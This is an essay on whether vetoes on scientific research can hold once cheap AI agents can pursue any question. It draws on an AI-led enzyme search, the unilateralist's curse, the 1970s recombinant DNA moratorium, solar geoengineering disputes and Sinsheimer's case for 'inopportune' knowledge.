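# Vetoes on scientific inquiry when AI can pursue any question

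## What a veto on inquiry is and what AI changes

A veto on inquiry is a decision, by anyone with the power to enforce it, that nobody may investigate a certain question or pursue it past a certain step. Governments, courts, funding agencies, journals and scientists acting together have imposed such vetoes on subjects from gene splicing to the design of the hydrogen bomb. These vetoes have usually been easier to enforce because research was expensive and few people had the training to do it. AI systems now do part of that research cheaply, and for people with much less training.

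A search that Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, announced in September 2026 gives an idea of the scale. Its scientists wanted new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They wrote one brief and gave Claude a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with little human direction, then ran the search. It took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026). One agent planned and ran each task, another reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. They scored 3,564 candidate families and filed 19 reports for people to read. The CRISPR-like system turned up on a side path, when an agent reading raw DNA noticed a run of repeats resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern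 gene editing. The agent then counted the repeats and checked the literature.

Accounts differ on how much of this the agents did alone. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, thought people had probably guided the search more than that. Either way, a day of computing did work that would have taken a team of specialists far longer. The question here was harmless, but someone could use a similar procedure to pursue a question that a government or a profession had decided to leave alone.

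### Knowledge that people hold it wrong to seek

Forbidden knowledge is knowledge that people think it is wrong to seek, either because of how they would have to get it or because of what would happen once they had it. For example, a trial that infects people without their consent is wrong because of its methods, even if the result would save lives. Working out how to make a virus spread more easily may harm nobody during the research, but it is wrong because of its consequences. People object to some research for both reasons.

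The distinction between objecting to the means of an inquiry and objecting to its consequences matters more once AI can do some of the work. An objection to the means no longer applies when someone finds an ethical way to get the same answer. If a model could predict from old medical records what a cruel experiment would have shown, the cruelty would no longer be a reason to forgo the knowledge. An objection to the consequences would still apply, and an easier way to find a dangerous recipe would strengthen it, because more people could get the recipe.

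Many of the hard cases involve dual-use research, which is done for good ends but has results that could also cause serious harm. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives gene drives as an example. A gene drive makes nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene, instead of the usual half. It might make mosquitoes unable to spread malaria, but it might also damage genetic diversity or be used for sabotage. A published method could be used for good or harm.

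The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "information hazard" to a risk of harm that arises when true information spreads, or might spread. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, observed that people easily overlook such risks because they are subtler than physical threats. The summary of his categories in *Types of information hazards* includes three that bear on vetoes:

- A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
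- An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details.
- An attention hazard lies in pointing at something already known.

An attention hazard complicates a public ban on a line of research, because people learn from the announcement where to look. AI probably also makes it easier to get from a general idea to its details. This once took years of training, but a capable model can now do some of the work.

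### The four steps and the levers at each

Research passes through roughly four steps, and a veto can take hold at any of them.

| Step | What people do there | Levers |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and analyzing | Pose the question, read, calculate, search existing data | Funding terms, control of data, refusal by a service |
| Physical experiment | Make or test something, or study people | Funding terms, criminal law, control of materials, approval by an ethics board |
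| Publication | Pass the findings to others | Editors' decisions, funding terms, court orders that stop publication |
| Application | Build, sell, release or use the result | Criminal law, control of materials, refusal by a service |

These levers differ in reach. Funding terms bind only those who take the money. Criminal law binds everyone in a territory, but enforcing it requires detecting the offense, and a calculation on a private computer leaves little evidence. Controlling data works while few copies exist, and controlling materials works when a project needs something scarce, like a pathogen sample. Refusal by a laboratory for hire, a DNA supplier or an AI company works when the researcher cannot do without its service.

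Journal editors have perhaps the mildest veto. In the early 2000s, after two published studies that some thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers that were especially open to misuse and to seek outside advice on them. Bostrom and his co-authors cite this as a rule that had no legal force but may still have helped. Such screening comes late, though, because researchers already have the knowledge by the time their manuscript reaches an editor.

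A moratorium is a temporary halt, voluntary or imposed, to a kind of research until stated conditions are met. American microbiologists agreed on one for recombinant DNA in 1974. It was feasible partly because the people who could do the experiments were few enough to reach an agreement.

Whether a veto on research can be enforced depends on chokepoints, which are steps that the research must pass through and that few enough parties control for a rule to be enforceable there. Experiments tend to have chokepoints because they need materials and equipment. In silico research, which is done entirely by computation, has fewer. US policy on dangerous pathogen research exempts it. Its chokepoints are the data, the computing power and the model, and all three are becoming easier to get.

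### What has become cheap

The research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this price has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later it cost $0.0004, a 725-fold drop. The price falls fastest, by 66% a quarter, just after AI first reaches a level of performance, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. Even so, a veto that relies on a calculation being expensive won't last long once any model can do the calculation.

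Exam questions are far from research, so a test from October 2026 is more informative. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert from a neighboring specialty much longer. Working alone with web search and software tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. In several cases, the graders first marked its answer wrong and then found the mistake was in the human solution.

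With web search switched off, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems in the same test. Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. If so, withdrawing a paper has little effect on models that have already learned from it. The test also included two open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so anyone can run and change them without the developer's consent. The better one, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 27 problems for about $37 in total. It was far behind the leader, but no company can withdraw it from the people who hold copies.

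Models have done less well on other physics tests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, asked five models to derive published results and then to work out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. The models got 49% to 68% of the derivations fully right and 19% to 74% of the changed-condition problems without outside materials, and they still made conceptual errors when they had tools. This uneven accuracy affects who gains, because an expert can catch a wrong derivation and ask again, while a beginner may not notice it.

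Many people can use such tools, and the number is growing. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's upper bound of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. A lack of expertise is also less of a barrier than it was. Agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, and Chandra's team notes that some of the people prompting them had no formal mathematical training.

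### What stays slow

The enzyme search also shows that the agents' speed does not extend to laboratory work. After the agents finished, Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that cells copy the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. As of the announcement, they had not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knew what the system does. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts the same pattern across science, with physical research tasks likely to advance proportionally less than digital ones by 2030.

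Materials slow research because somebody has to buy, grow or build them. Research on people is slow too, because a trial needs volunteers, their consent, and time for side effects to appear. Neither limit is fixed. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, by Catherine Aiken, Steph Batalis and Greg Tananbaum in Issues in Science and Technology, describes self-driving laboratories that run chemical and biological experiments, and AI interviewers that question research subjects at a scale no human staff could manage. These still need equipment and participants, which rules can restrict, but experiments may need fewer skilled people.

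Choosing a good question is also slow. Chandra and his co-authors found that AI agents, when asked to propose new physics problems, dwell on details that a human would find dull. This limits autonomous science but does little to protect a veto, because somebody has often already identified the forbidden question as important.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several people could each, acting alone, take a step that is in fact harmful. They all want what is best for everyone, and their estimates of the step's value are unbiased but contain some error. Most will see that it is a bad idea and hold back. But the step goes ahead if even one of them overestimates its value enough, and this becomes more likely as the number of people grows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

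In their model, each of N people has probability *p* of judging a harmful step to be good, so the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. If the step's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of judging it good. The chance that at least one acts is then about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

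The physicist Joseph Rotblat was in something like this position in 1939. He noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, and realized that a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell no one, though he correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb. Bostrom and his co-authors credit him with setting off the British bomb project. He later thought he had overestimated the German threat.

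The same arithmetic roughly shows how AI affects a veto at the first step, asking the question. Let *p* now be the probability that any one party pursues the question in some period, for whatever reason, and let *n* be the number of parties able to pursue it. The question stays unasked with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Parties able to pursue the question | Chance that each one does | Chance that it stays unasked |
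|---|---|---|
| 10 laboratories | 1% | about 90% |
| 10,000 users | 0.1% | about 0.005% |
| 10,000 users | 0.01% | about 37% |
| 10,000 users | 0.001% | about 90% |

The users in the second row are ten times as restrained as the laboratories, yet the veto almost certainly fails. To restore the 90% chance that it holds, they would have to be a thousand times as restrained as the laboratories.

These numbers are only an illustration. The model treats the parties as equally able, which they are not. If only 100 of the 10,000 users could get a correct answer and recognize it, the question would stay effectively unanswered with a probability of 90%, the same as with the ten laboratories. Better and cheaper AI increases the number of such users. The model also assumes that everyone decides independently, but users share norms, laws and often a supplier, so a refusal by one AI company changes *p*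 for all its customers. Asking a question also does not amount to doing harm. If the answer is useless without an experiment that only ten laboratories can perform, the first row of the table still describes that step.

In practice, institutions do much to limit the unilateralist's curse. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher whose software flags a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because drug development has many stages designed to catch such dangers. He thinks the curse is a problem where there are no such stages: rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas, and new technologies.

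Careful reasoning also helps, within limits. Someone deciding whether to go ahead can reason that her choice matters only if everybody else has held back, and that their restraint is evidence against going ahead. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* models this with 15 authors deciding whether to write a risky paper, each with an impression that is right 75% of the time. If they all simply follow their impressions, somebody writes a harmful paper 99% of the time. If they take one another's restraint into account, this falls to about 43%. A majority vote would bring it below 2%, but the authors would have to know who the others are, and ten thousand anonymous users do not. None of these methods stops a person who wants the harm.

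Bostrom and his colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should hold back more than their own judgment suggests, for example by deferring to existing rules or to a vote. One objection is that a lot of progress came from people who defied the majority, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats the historical record as a reason to reject their conclusion. Bostrom and his colleagues raise the objection themselves, using Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as their case. They reply that successful defiance may be easier to remember, and that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that a push toward acting alone did some good. Neither side has a count of cases, so the historical record does little to settle the disagreement.

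The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse to vetoes. When any one of several bodies can block a project, the most pessimistic one decides. If ten boards each had to approve a worthwhile study, and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing it, about 40% of such studies would never start.

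## Who may stop research: recombinant DNA and solar geoengineering

When several bodies can each block a study, they often disagree about which of them has the right to block it. In the 1970s, molecular biologists, a federal agency and a city council each restricted work on recombinant DNA, DNA that researchers join from different organisms. Since 2021, an Indigenous council, a California city and several US states have acted against outdoor tests of solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight.

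### Scientists halt their own experiments

By 1973, biologists could cut DNA with enzymes, join pieces from different species and put the result into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the foreign DNA as it multiplied. Some of them worried that the new DNA might spread unpredictably, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

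Scientists at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risk. The result was a letter in the journal *Science* on July 26, 1974, from a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, that might give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have
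- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria

They advised caution, but not a halt, in putting other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

The signers had authority because they knew the work and were willing to give some of it up, though they had no legal power over anyone. The letter's references cite recombinant DNA experiments by four of the eleven signers, and Berg had already shelved a plan to put DNA from a monkey tumor virus into *E. coli*. The signers admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a halt might prevent some worthwhile experiments. Many scientists protested.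 Even so, everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Compliance was probably easier because the halt covered only certain experiments and the signers wanted a meeting within months to reconsider it.

That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. About 150 people came, mostly scientists, along with 16 members of the press and a few lawyers. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with more physical and biological containment for experiments that seemed riskier. Physical containment ranged from ordinary careful laboratory practice to sealed rooms under low air pressure. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants still advised against a few experiments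 altogether, such as cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

In June 1976, the NIH turned this scheme into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. Compliance was a condition of NIH funding, so private companies could ignore the guidelines.

Critics have long objected that Asilomar's agenda was too narrow. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) describes the meeting's purpose as reviewing scientific progress and discussing how to deal with biohazards. The organizers left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Only specialists knew enough to contribute much on containment, so focusing on it also limited who had a say. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer went further and questioned whether people should seek some of this knowledge at all.

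Berg later replied that laboratory safety was the pressing question in 1975, and that gene therapy and deliberate misuse were still far off and could be taken up by others when they became imminent. His reply is fair for gene therapy, since the first approved trial to treat a patient was 15 years away, but less convincing for weapons, because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret program to engineer pathogens. But a wider agenda would hardly have stopped that program, and it might have kept the participants from agreeing on anything in the few days they had. When scientists returned to Asilomar in 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, they did discuss biological weapons, and many signed a statement against creating mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

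### The Cambridge review board

The NIH guidelines did not settle the matter in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory for P3 experiments. Opponents, including some Harvard scientists, took their case to the city council, which held two public meetings in the summer of 1976. At the second, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, and it set up a board to study the hazards. None of the board's nine members did scientific research, though several worked in public health, according to "Current Opinion," an article in the magazine *Science for the People*. The magazine was written by left-wing scientists who welcomed the public debate.

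The council extended the moratorium while the board spent months hearing from both sides. In January 1977, the board recommended that the research go ahead in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions. The next month, the city adopted rules that went beyond the federal ones. Each institution's biohazards committee had to include someone representing the laboratory technicians, and people doing the work had to have safety training. The Harvard Crimson reported that the biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, were both impressed. Wald said the board had "exercised sober judgement".

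So laypeople with enough time reached a position close to that of the scientists, and some of what the city added protected the workers nearest the hazard. This was only one board, in a city with unusually many experts to question. The city's rules also covered laboratories that the NIH's did not, because a local ordinance binds every laboratory in the city, whoever funds it. The city then set up a permanent Biohazards Committee. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes three members of the original board advising the committee that December. The rules did not drive the field away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology.

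Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA within a few years, but none passed. Meanwhile, the NIH relaxed its guidelines. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH and later wrote a memoir of the dispute, dates the revision to 1976–78 and the winding down to 1979–81. Researchers had learned that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the gut. In an NIH test, mice given bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus did not become infected. By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA experiments no longer needed special approval.

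The moratorium therefore held until the conditions for lifting it were met, and later evidence supported lifting it. All these rules applied to laboratory work. AI systems can now help design a DNA molecule, and rules like those of Cambridge would cover anyone who made the molecule in a laboratory but not the design work.

### A balloon that never flew

The best-studied form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection, which would spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, reports that a wide variety of climate models show it could start to lower global temperatures within months. The cooling would be uneven and would change rainfall, and the models differ on whether some regions would get more rain or less. So one country's decision to use it could affect harvests in another.

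Frank Keutsch and David Keith of Harvard designed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) to measure how such particles behave in a plume behind a balloon. They planned a first flight for June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden. The flight would have tested only the equipment and released no particles (The Harvard Crimson, 2021), but the team hoped to release some on a later flight.

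Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia's Kola peninsula. Nobody had consulted them about the flight. They heard of it from an Indigenous environmental network campaigning against geoengineering, according to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a study of the dispute. In February 2021, the Saami Council, which represents Saami organizations, and Swedish environmental groups wrote to Harvard's advisory committee for the project. Their *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned of "risks of catastrophic consequences" from the technology and complained that neither the Saami nor Swedish society had been able to take part in the decision. At the end of March, the Swedish Space Corporation, which runs the launch site, agreed with Harvard not to fly.

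The Saami Council had no legal power to ground the balloon. It succeeded because the flight needed a launch site, and the site's operator did not want to go ahead over the council's objection. The flight itself would have harmed nobody, so the council was objecting to what might follow. *Dimming the midnight sun?* explains why it did not wait for something more dangerous. Indigenous peoples have found that once a developer has spent money on a project, consultation often amounts to hearing what others have already decided, so an early refusal may be the only effective one.

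The council later asked Harvard to abandon the whole project, and more than 30 Indigenous organizations signed its letter. The team suspended work in August 2023, and Keutsch announced in March 2024 that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. Scientific American reported that he felt it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues". In Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024), campaigners credited years of international pressure for the outcome. Both accounts may be partly true, since years without a flight would make other research look more attractive.

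By then, others had already released particles. In 2022, the founder of a start-up called Make Sunsets launched balloons carrying sulfur dioxide from Mexico without seeking the Mexican government's permission. In *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* (Temple, 2024), the climate economist Gernot Wagner says that when responsible researchers hold back, this "gives ample room for irresponsible actors". This case does not prove that the veto made things worse, because the founder might have gone ahead anyway. But the veto stopped the team that had published its plans and accepted outside advice, while doing nothing to constrain the founder.

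### A city and several states say no

In April 2024, University of Washington researchers began spraying sea-salt mist from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. Their program studied marine cloud brightening, which would use sea salt to make clouds reflect more sunlight. They wanted to see how the particles spread so they could improve atmospheric models. According to CBS News, the researchers said the spraying was not meant to alter clouds.

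City officials halted the tests to look into the risks. According to the Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*, the city's consultants found "little to no risk" to people or wildlife. Staff recommended letting the spraying continue, perhaps with air monitors, but on June 4 the council unanimously refused to let it continue. As the museum's landlord, the city could use its lease to stop the tests. According to the City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024), the council refused because the researchers had not told the city or the public in advance, or contacted the regional air and water regulators. The council also wanted more analysis of the health effects, especially because young people were often nearby.

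The complaint about notice is hard to answer because it would hold even if the mist were harmless. The request for more health analysis is harder to defend, given that the city's own consultants had found so little danger. A member of Harvard's SCoPEx committee wrote in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024) that they respected Alameda's decision but feared that the public rejections there and in Sweden would make researchers more secretive. The member added that one researcher had already said so.

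Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have gone further and banned such work. Florida's law covers any release of substances into the air "for the express purpose of affecting the temperature, weather, climate, or intensity of sunlight". Megan Husted objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* that nobody was doing this in Florida. She blames misinformation, especially the "chemtrail" theory that the trails behind aircraft are secret chemical spraying. By her count, legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills against geoengineering or weather modification in the most recent session, and only one became law.

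### Modelling continues

The vetoes applied to physical experiments. They did not stop research on computers, and they barely affected the earlier step of asking and analyzing questions. Most work on solar geoengineering had always taken place indoors or in climate models, and the Florida wording applies only to releases into the air. When Harvard ended SCoPEx, Shaw and Stock announced in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the university's solar geoengineering research would continue, including the science and engineering.

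The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has since become one of the main funders of the field, with a £56.8 million program of 22 projects. Much of it is modelling and other indoor or desk work, but ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* also lists five outdoor experiments:

| Experiment | Place | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping seawater onto Arctic ice so that it freezes and thickens the ice | Northern Canada | Began in January 2026 |
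| Spraying seawater to make clouds more reflective | Great Barrier Reef, Australia | Continues earlier Australian work |
| Spraying seawater to make clouds more reflective | UK | Early planning; not before 2028 |
| Giving fog an electric charge | UK | Early planning; outdoor tests possible in winter 2027 |
| Exposing milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere in a container | UK or abroad | Early planning; no dust released |

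ARIA requires the effects of every test to fade within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Before a test begins, the researchers must consult local people, and independent assessors must publish a review of its environmental impact and legality. An independent oversight committee then makes a recommendation, and ARIA's chief executive decides. Symes (2026), in *Exploring Climate Cooling*, argues for doing the research now, because otherwise somebody might use these technologies without good evidence or public debate. Symes has a stake in this argument because he directs the program. The Saami Council fears that testing leads to use, but that does not refute his argument, since testing could also show that an approach is too dangerous to use.

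Models cannot replace all outdoor work because they simplify the atmosphere. ARIA says it funds outdoor tests only where modelling and indoor work cannot answer an essential question, so people who can block those tests have some power over what anyone learns. AI could reduce that power a little, because some AI climate models need far less computing than conventional ones, which makes it easier to try many scenarios. But a model trained on past weather may be unreliable at predicting the effects of solar geoengineering, which nobody has yet deployed.

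A veto could also cover modelling. Hundreds of researchers have signed a call for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, under which governments would stop publicly funding research in the field, whether computer studies or balloon experiments. The field has still grown. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), though they remained deeply divided over money, governance and use. The research has not settled the main question. Gruener (2026) points out in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that the first papers date from the 1960s, but nobody yet knows whether the world could ever use aerosol injection responsibly. Her organization's plan for finding out has 45 research activities.

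### Expertise, accountability, exposure and reach

Scientists claim a say because they understand the work, and in 1974 hardly anyone else could have spotted the danger. But experts who judge their own field have an interest in the answer. Herbert Boyer, who signed the Berg letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech two years later. Asilomar's participants wanted to get back to work, and the agency that wrote the guidelines also paid for the research. These interests don't show that the scientists judged wrongly, and the evidence suggests that they were too cautious, if anything. Still, such interests give outsiders a reason to want a check. Harvard's committee on SCoPEx and ARIA's oversight committee are attempts to provide one, but both only advise, though ARIA's may criticize a decision in public.

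The 1974 moratorium was also easier to enforce because the people who could do the experiments were the same people who understood the danger. Someone working with an AI agent may be able to plan an experiment without belonging to any profession whose members could talk them out of it. AI companies now have some of the control that a profession once had, because they choose what their models refuse to help with. But a lay board like the one in Cambridge could also use AI to question what experts tell it.

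Hank Greely, who directs Stanford's Center for Law and the Biosciences, told New Humanist that scientists can set their own rules only as far as society lets them. Elected bodies can claim to speak for society because voters can remove them. In the same article, Heather Douglas, a philosopher at Michigan State University, argued that moral issues belong in politics.

Legislators often know little about the research, and a well-organized group can capture them. If Husted is right, the Florida ban is an example of both. Even a well-meant law can stop more than legislators intended if it is vague. Douglas's example is a 1996 law that barred the US Centers for Disease Control from using certain funds to "advocate or promote gun control". The agency took this as a ban on all research into gun violence, and Congress did not clarify it until 2018. The Cambridge council also knew little about the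 research it was judging, so it made its halt temporary and listened to a board that had time to learn. Alameda's council also had expert advice, but rejected it.

People who would bear the risk of an experiment have perhaps the most intuitive claim to a veto. One of Greely's two rules for research is not to do things to people without their consent. But deciding who counts as exposed is difficult. A test balloon over Kiruna would have exposed the Saami to almost nothing, while full-scale geoengineering would affect everyone, including people on low-lying islands who might want it. The Saami therefore had a strong claim to be consulted about a project in their homeland, but a weaker one to decide for everybody whether the research should happen. Giving every affected community a veto would create the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because the most worried community could block knowledge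 that would benefit the whole world.

It can also be unclear who speaks for a community. *Dimming the midnight sun?* describes an ocean fertilization experiment in Haida Gwaii, off western Canada, that had the consent of one of two Haida band councils, although many Haida people rejected it. The study contrasts Kiruna with a cloud-brightening test at the Great Barrier Reef, where the researchers obtained the traditional owners' consent and included a community observer. In *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024) argue that standard rules set up in advance could reduce such conflicts. Jinnah, who chaired the SCoPEx committee, told UC Santa Cruz (2024) that researchers should seek people's views at the start and involve them more as an outdoor experiment gets closer. This approach would answer the complaint about process but would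 not satisfy people who oppose geoengineering itself.

Only an international body could claim to represent everyone a change in the climate would affect. But such bodies are slow and have barely acted on solar geoengineering. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two proposed resolutions on it and adopted neither. In ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), 35 academics, policy experts and campaigners played governments and other parties in three simulated crises, and failed each time to agree on how to govern aerosol injection. Those playing governments exploited the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. Real governments would have more at stake and probably even less reason to give way.

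Some researchers think the precautionary principle in international law already points to not using solar geoengineering at all, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). No body enforces that reading, so it binds only governments that accept it. How much delay matters depends partly on who could act in the meantime. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. If that is right, governments have some time to negotiate over full-scale use. The same reasoning doesn't extend to small releases, which a start-up can carry out with a balloon.

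## Sinsheimer's argument for forbidden knowledge

The disputes over recombinant DNA and geoengineering were mostly about particular experiments. Robert Sinsheimer argued more broadly that scientists might need to leave certain questions alone even when the research itself would hurt nobody. In *The Presumptions of Science*, Sinsheimer (1978) called the answers to such questions "inopportune" knowledge, which he preferred to "forbidden". He meant knowledge that would harm people if they acquired it at the wrong stage of social development, and that might even stop them from learning anything more. He compared this to a growing organism, which must use its genetic information in the right order to avoid disaster.

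The comparison is limited because evolution has tested the order of an embryo's development over many generations, whereas humanity makes each discovery once and nobody knows what the right order would be. The case that some knowledge is inopportune therefore has to rest on other reasons.

### The steps of the argument

Sinsheimer, in *An Inquiry Into Inquiry*, had set out most of those reasons in a Caltech magazine in 1976. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

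1. Society already limits research to protect people. Scientists may not experiment on people against their will, for example, and several governments have agreed not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.
2. Some knowledge would almost certainly do more harm than good in society as it is, even if getting it were harmless.
3. Society cannot reliably stop people from using what scientists discover.
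4. Scientists can influence the order in which discoveries come.
5. Scientists should therefore sometimes hold back from a question, at least for a time.

Sinsheimer's argument depends mostly on the claim that society cannot control how discoveries are used. He rejected many scientists' view that their job was to find things out and society's job was to decide what to do with the findings, calling it "very largely a cop-out". In a free-enterprise society, he wrote, people will usually adopt anything that gives pleasure, makes a profit or seems to strengthen national defense. He doubted that anyone would like living under the controls needed to prevent this, or that science would thrive under them. He also argued that some people will always want to do harm.

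Sinsheimer thought that motivation and inspiration partly determine what scientists find, so the order of discoveries is not fixed. He wanted the power to predict misfortunes to develop together with the power to prevent them. He asked, for instance, what use it was to foresee the effects of a genetic defect that no doctor could treat.

Sinsheimer expected only a few cases to justify restraint, and he wanted "guidance and pacing, not eternal prohibition". He also conceded that history suggested people would abuse the power to restrain science, with examples from the Inquisition to Lysenko, whose politically backed theories crushed genetics in the Soviet Union. But he did not say what would have to change before an inopportune question became opportune, and without such a condition a pause can easily become permanent.

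The argument also contains a tension, because it is not obvious why a society too weak to stop people from using a discovery could stop them from making one. In 1976, the reason was that far fewer people could do the research than could use the results, and most of those researchers depended on public money.

### What became of his examples

Sinsheimer gave four examples of research likely to do more harm than good. One was cheaper isotope separation, which would bring "slightly cheaper power, far easier bombs". Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power plants usually need a few percent and bombs about 90%, and the same machines can produce both. He was right about the danger. In the mid-1970s, the metallurgist A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran,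 Libya and North Korea. But a veto in 1976 would have come too late to stop the centrifuge, which European companies were already using. Since then, governments have relied on secrecy, export controls and inspections, which have slowed but not stopped the spread of enrichment.

He also warned that a simple way to choose a child's sex could unbalance the population, and this happened too. In the mid-2000s, China had about 118 newborn boys for every 100 girls, compared with a natural ratio of about 105. The main cause was ultrasound followed by abortion. Doctors had developed ultrasound for other purposes, so a veto on research into sex selection would not have covered it. South Korea's ratio was almost as skewed around 1990 but returned to normal within two decades, as attitudes to daughters changed and the government enforced limits on sex testing. So society had more control over the use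 of this technology than Sinsheimer expected, though only after years of harm.

His other two fears have not come true so far. He questioned "indiscriminate" research on aging because he doubted that people should be kept young for as long as possible. Governments kept funding the field, and some drugs lengthen the lives of mice, but doctors have no treatment that greatly extends human life. He also opposed attempts to contact extraterrestrial intelligence. He thought humans might lose heart on meeting far superior minds, and scientists might see no point in working on questions that somebody else had already answered. The US Congress ended NASA's search for signals in 1993, mainly over cost. Private donors paid for more searches, but nobody has found a signal. AI now sometimes solves scientists' problems before they do, which is a mild version of the experience he feared, but scientists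 have kept working.

Sinsheimer's view of what was opportune may also have changed. In 1985, as chancellor of the University of California, Santa Cruz, he held one of the first meetings to plan sequencing the human genome. Sequencing was bound to reveal many genetic defects long before anyone could treat them.

### Can anyone judge knowledge in advance?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume their own infallibility, because the opinion may be true. This applies only partly to Sinsheimer, who worried about findings that would be true. But a veto also relies on a forecast of harm, and forecasters make mistakes. Open inquiry can correct them, as it did when experiments showed that the first fears about recombinant DNA were exaggerated. A permanent ban would have prevented those experiments. Mill accepted some limits. He thought a newspaper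 may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the authorities may punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a dealer's house. By the same reasoning, a recipe for a weapon deserves less protection than a general theory.

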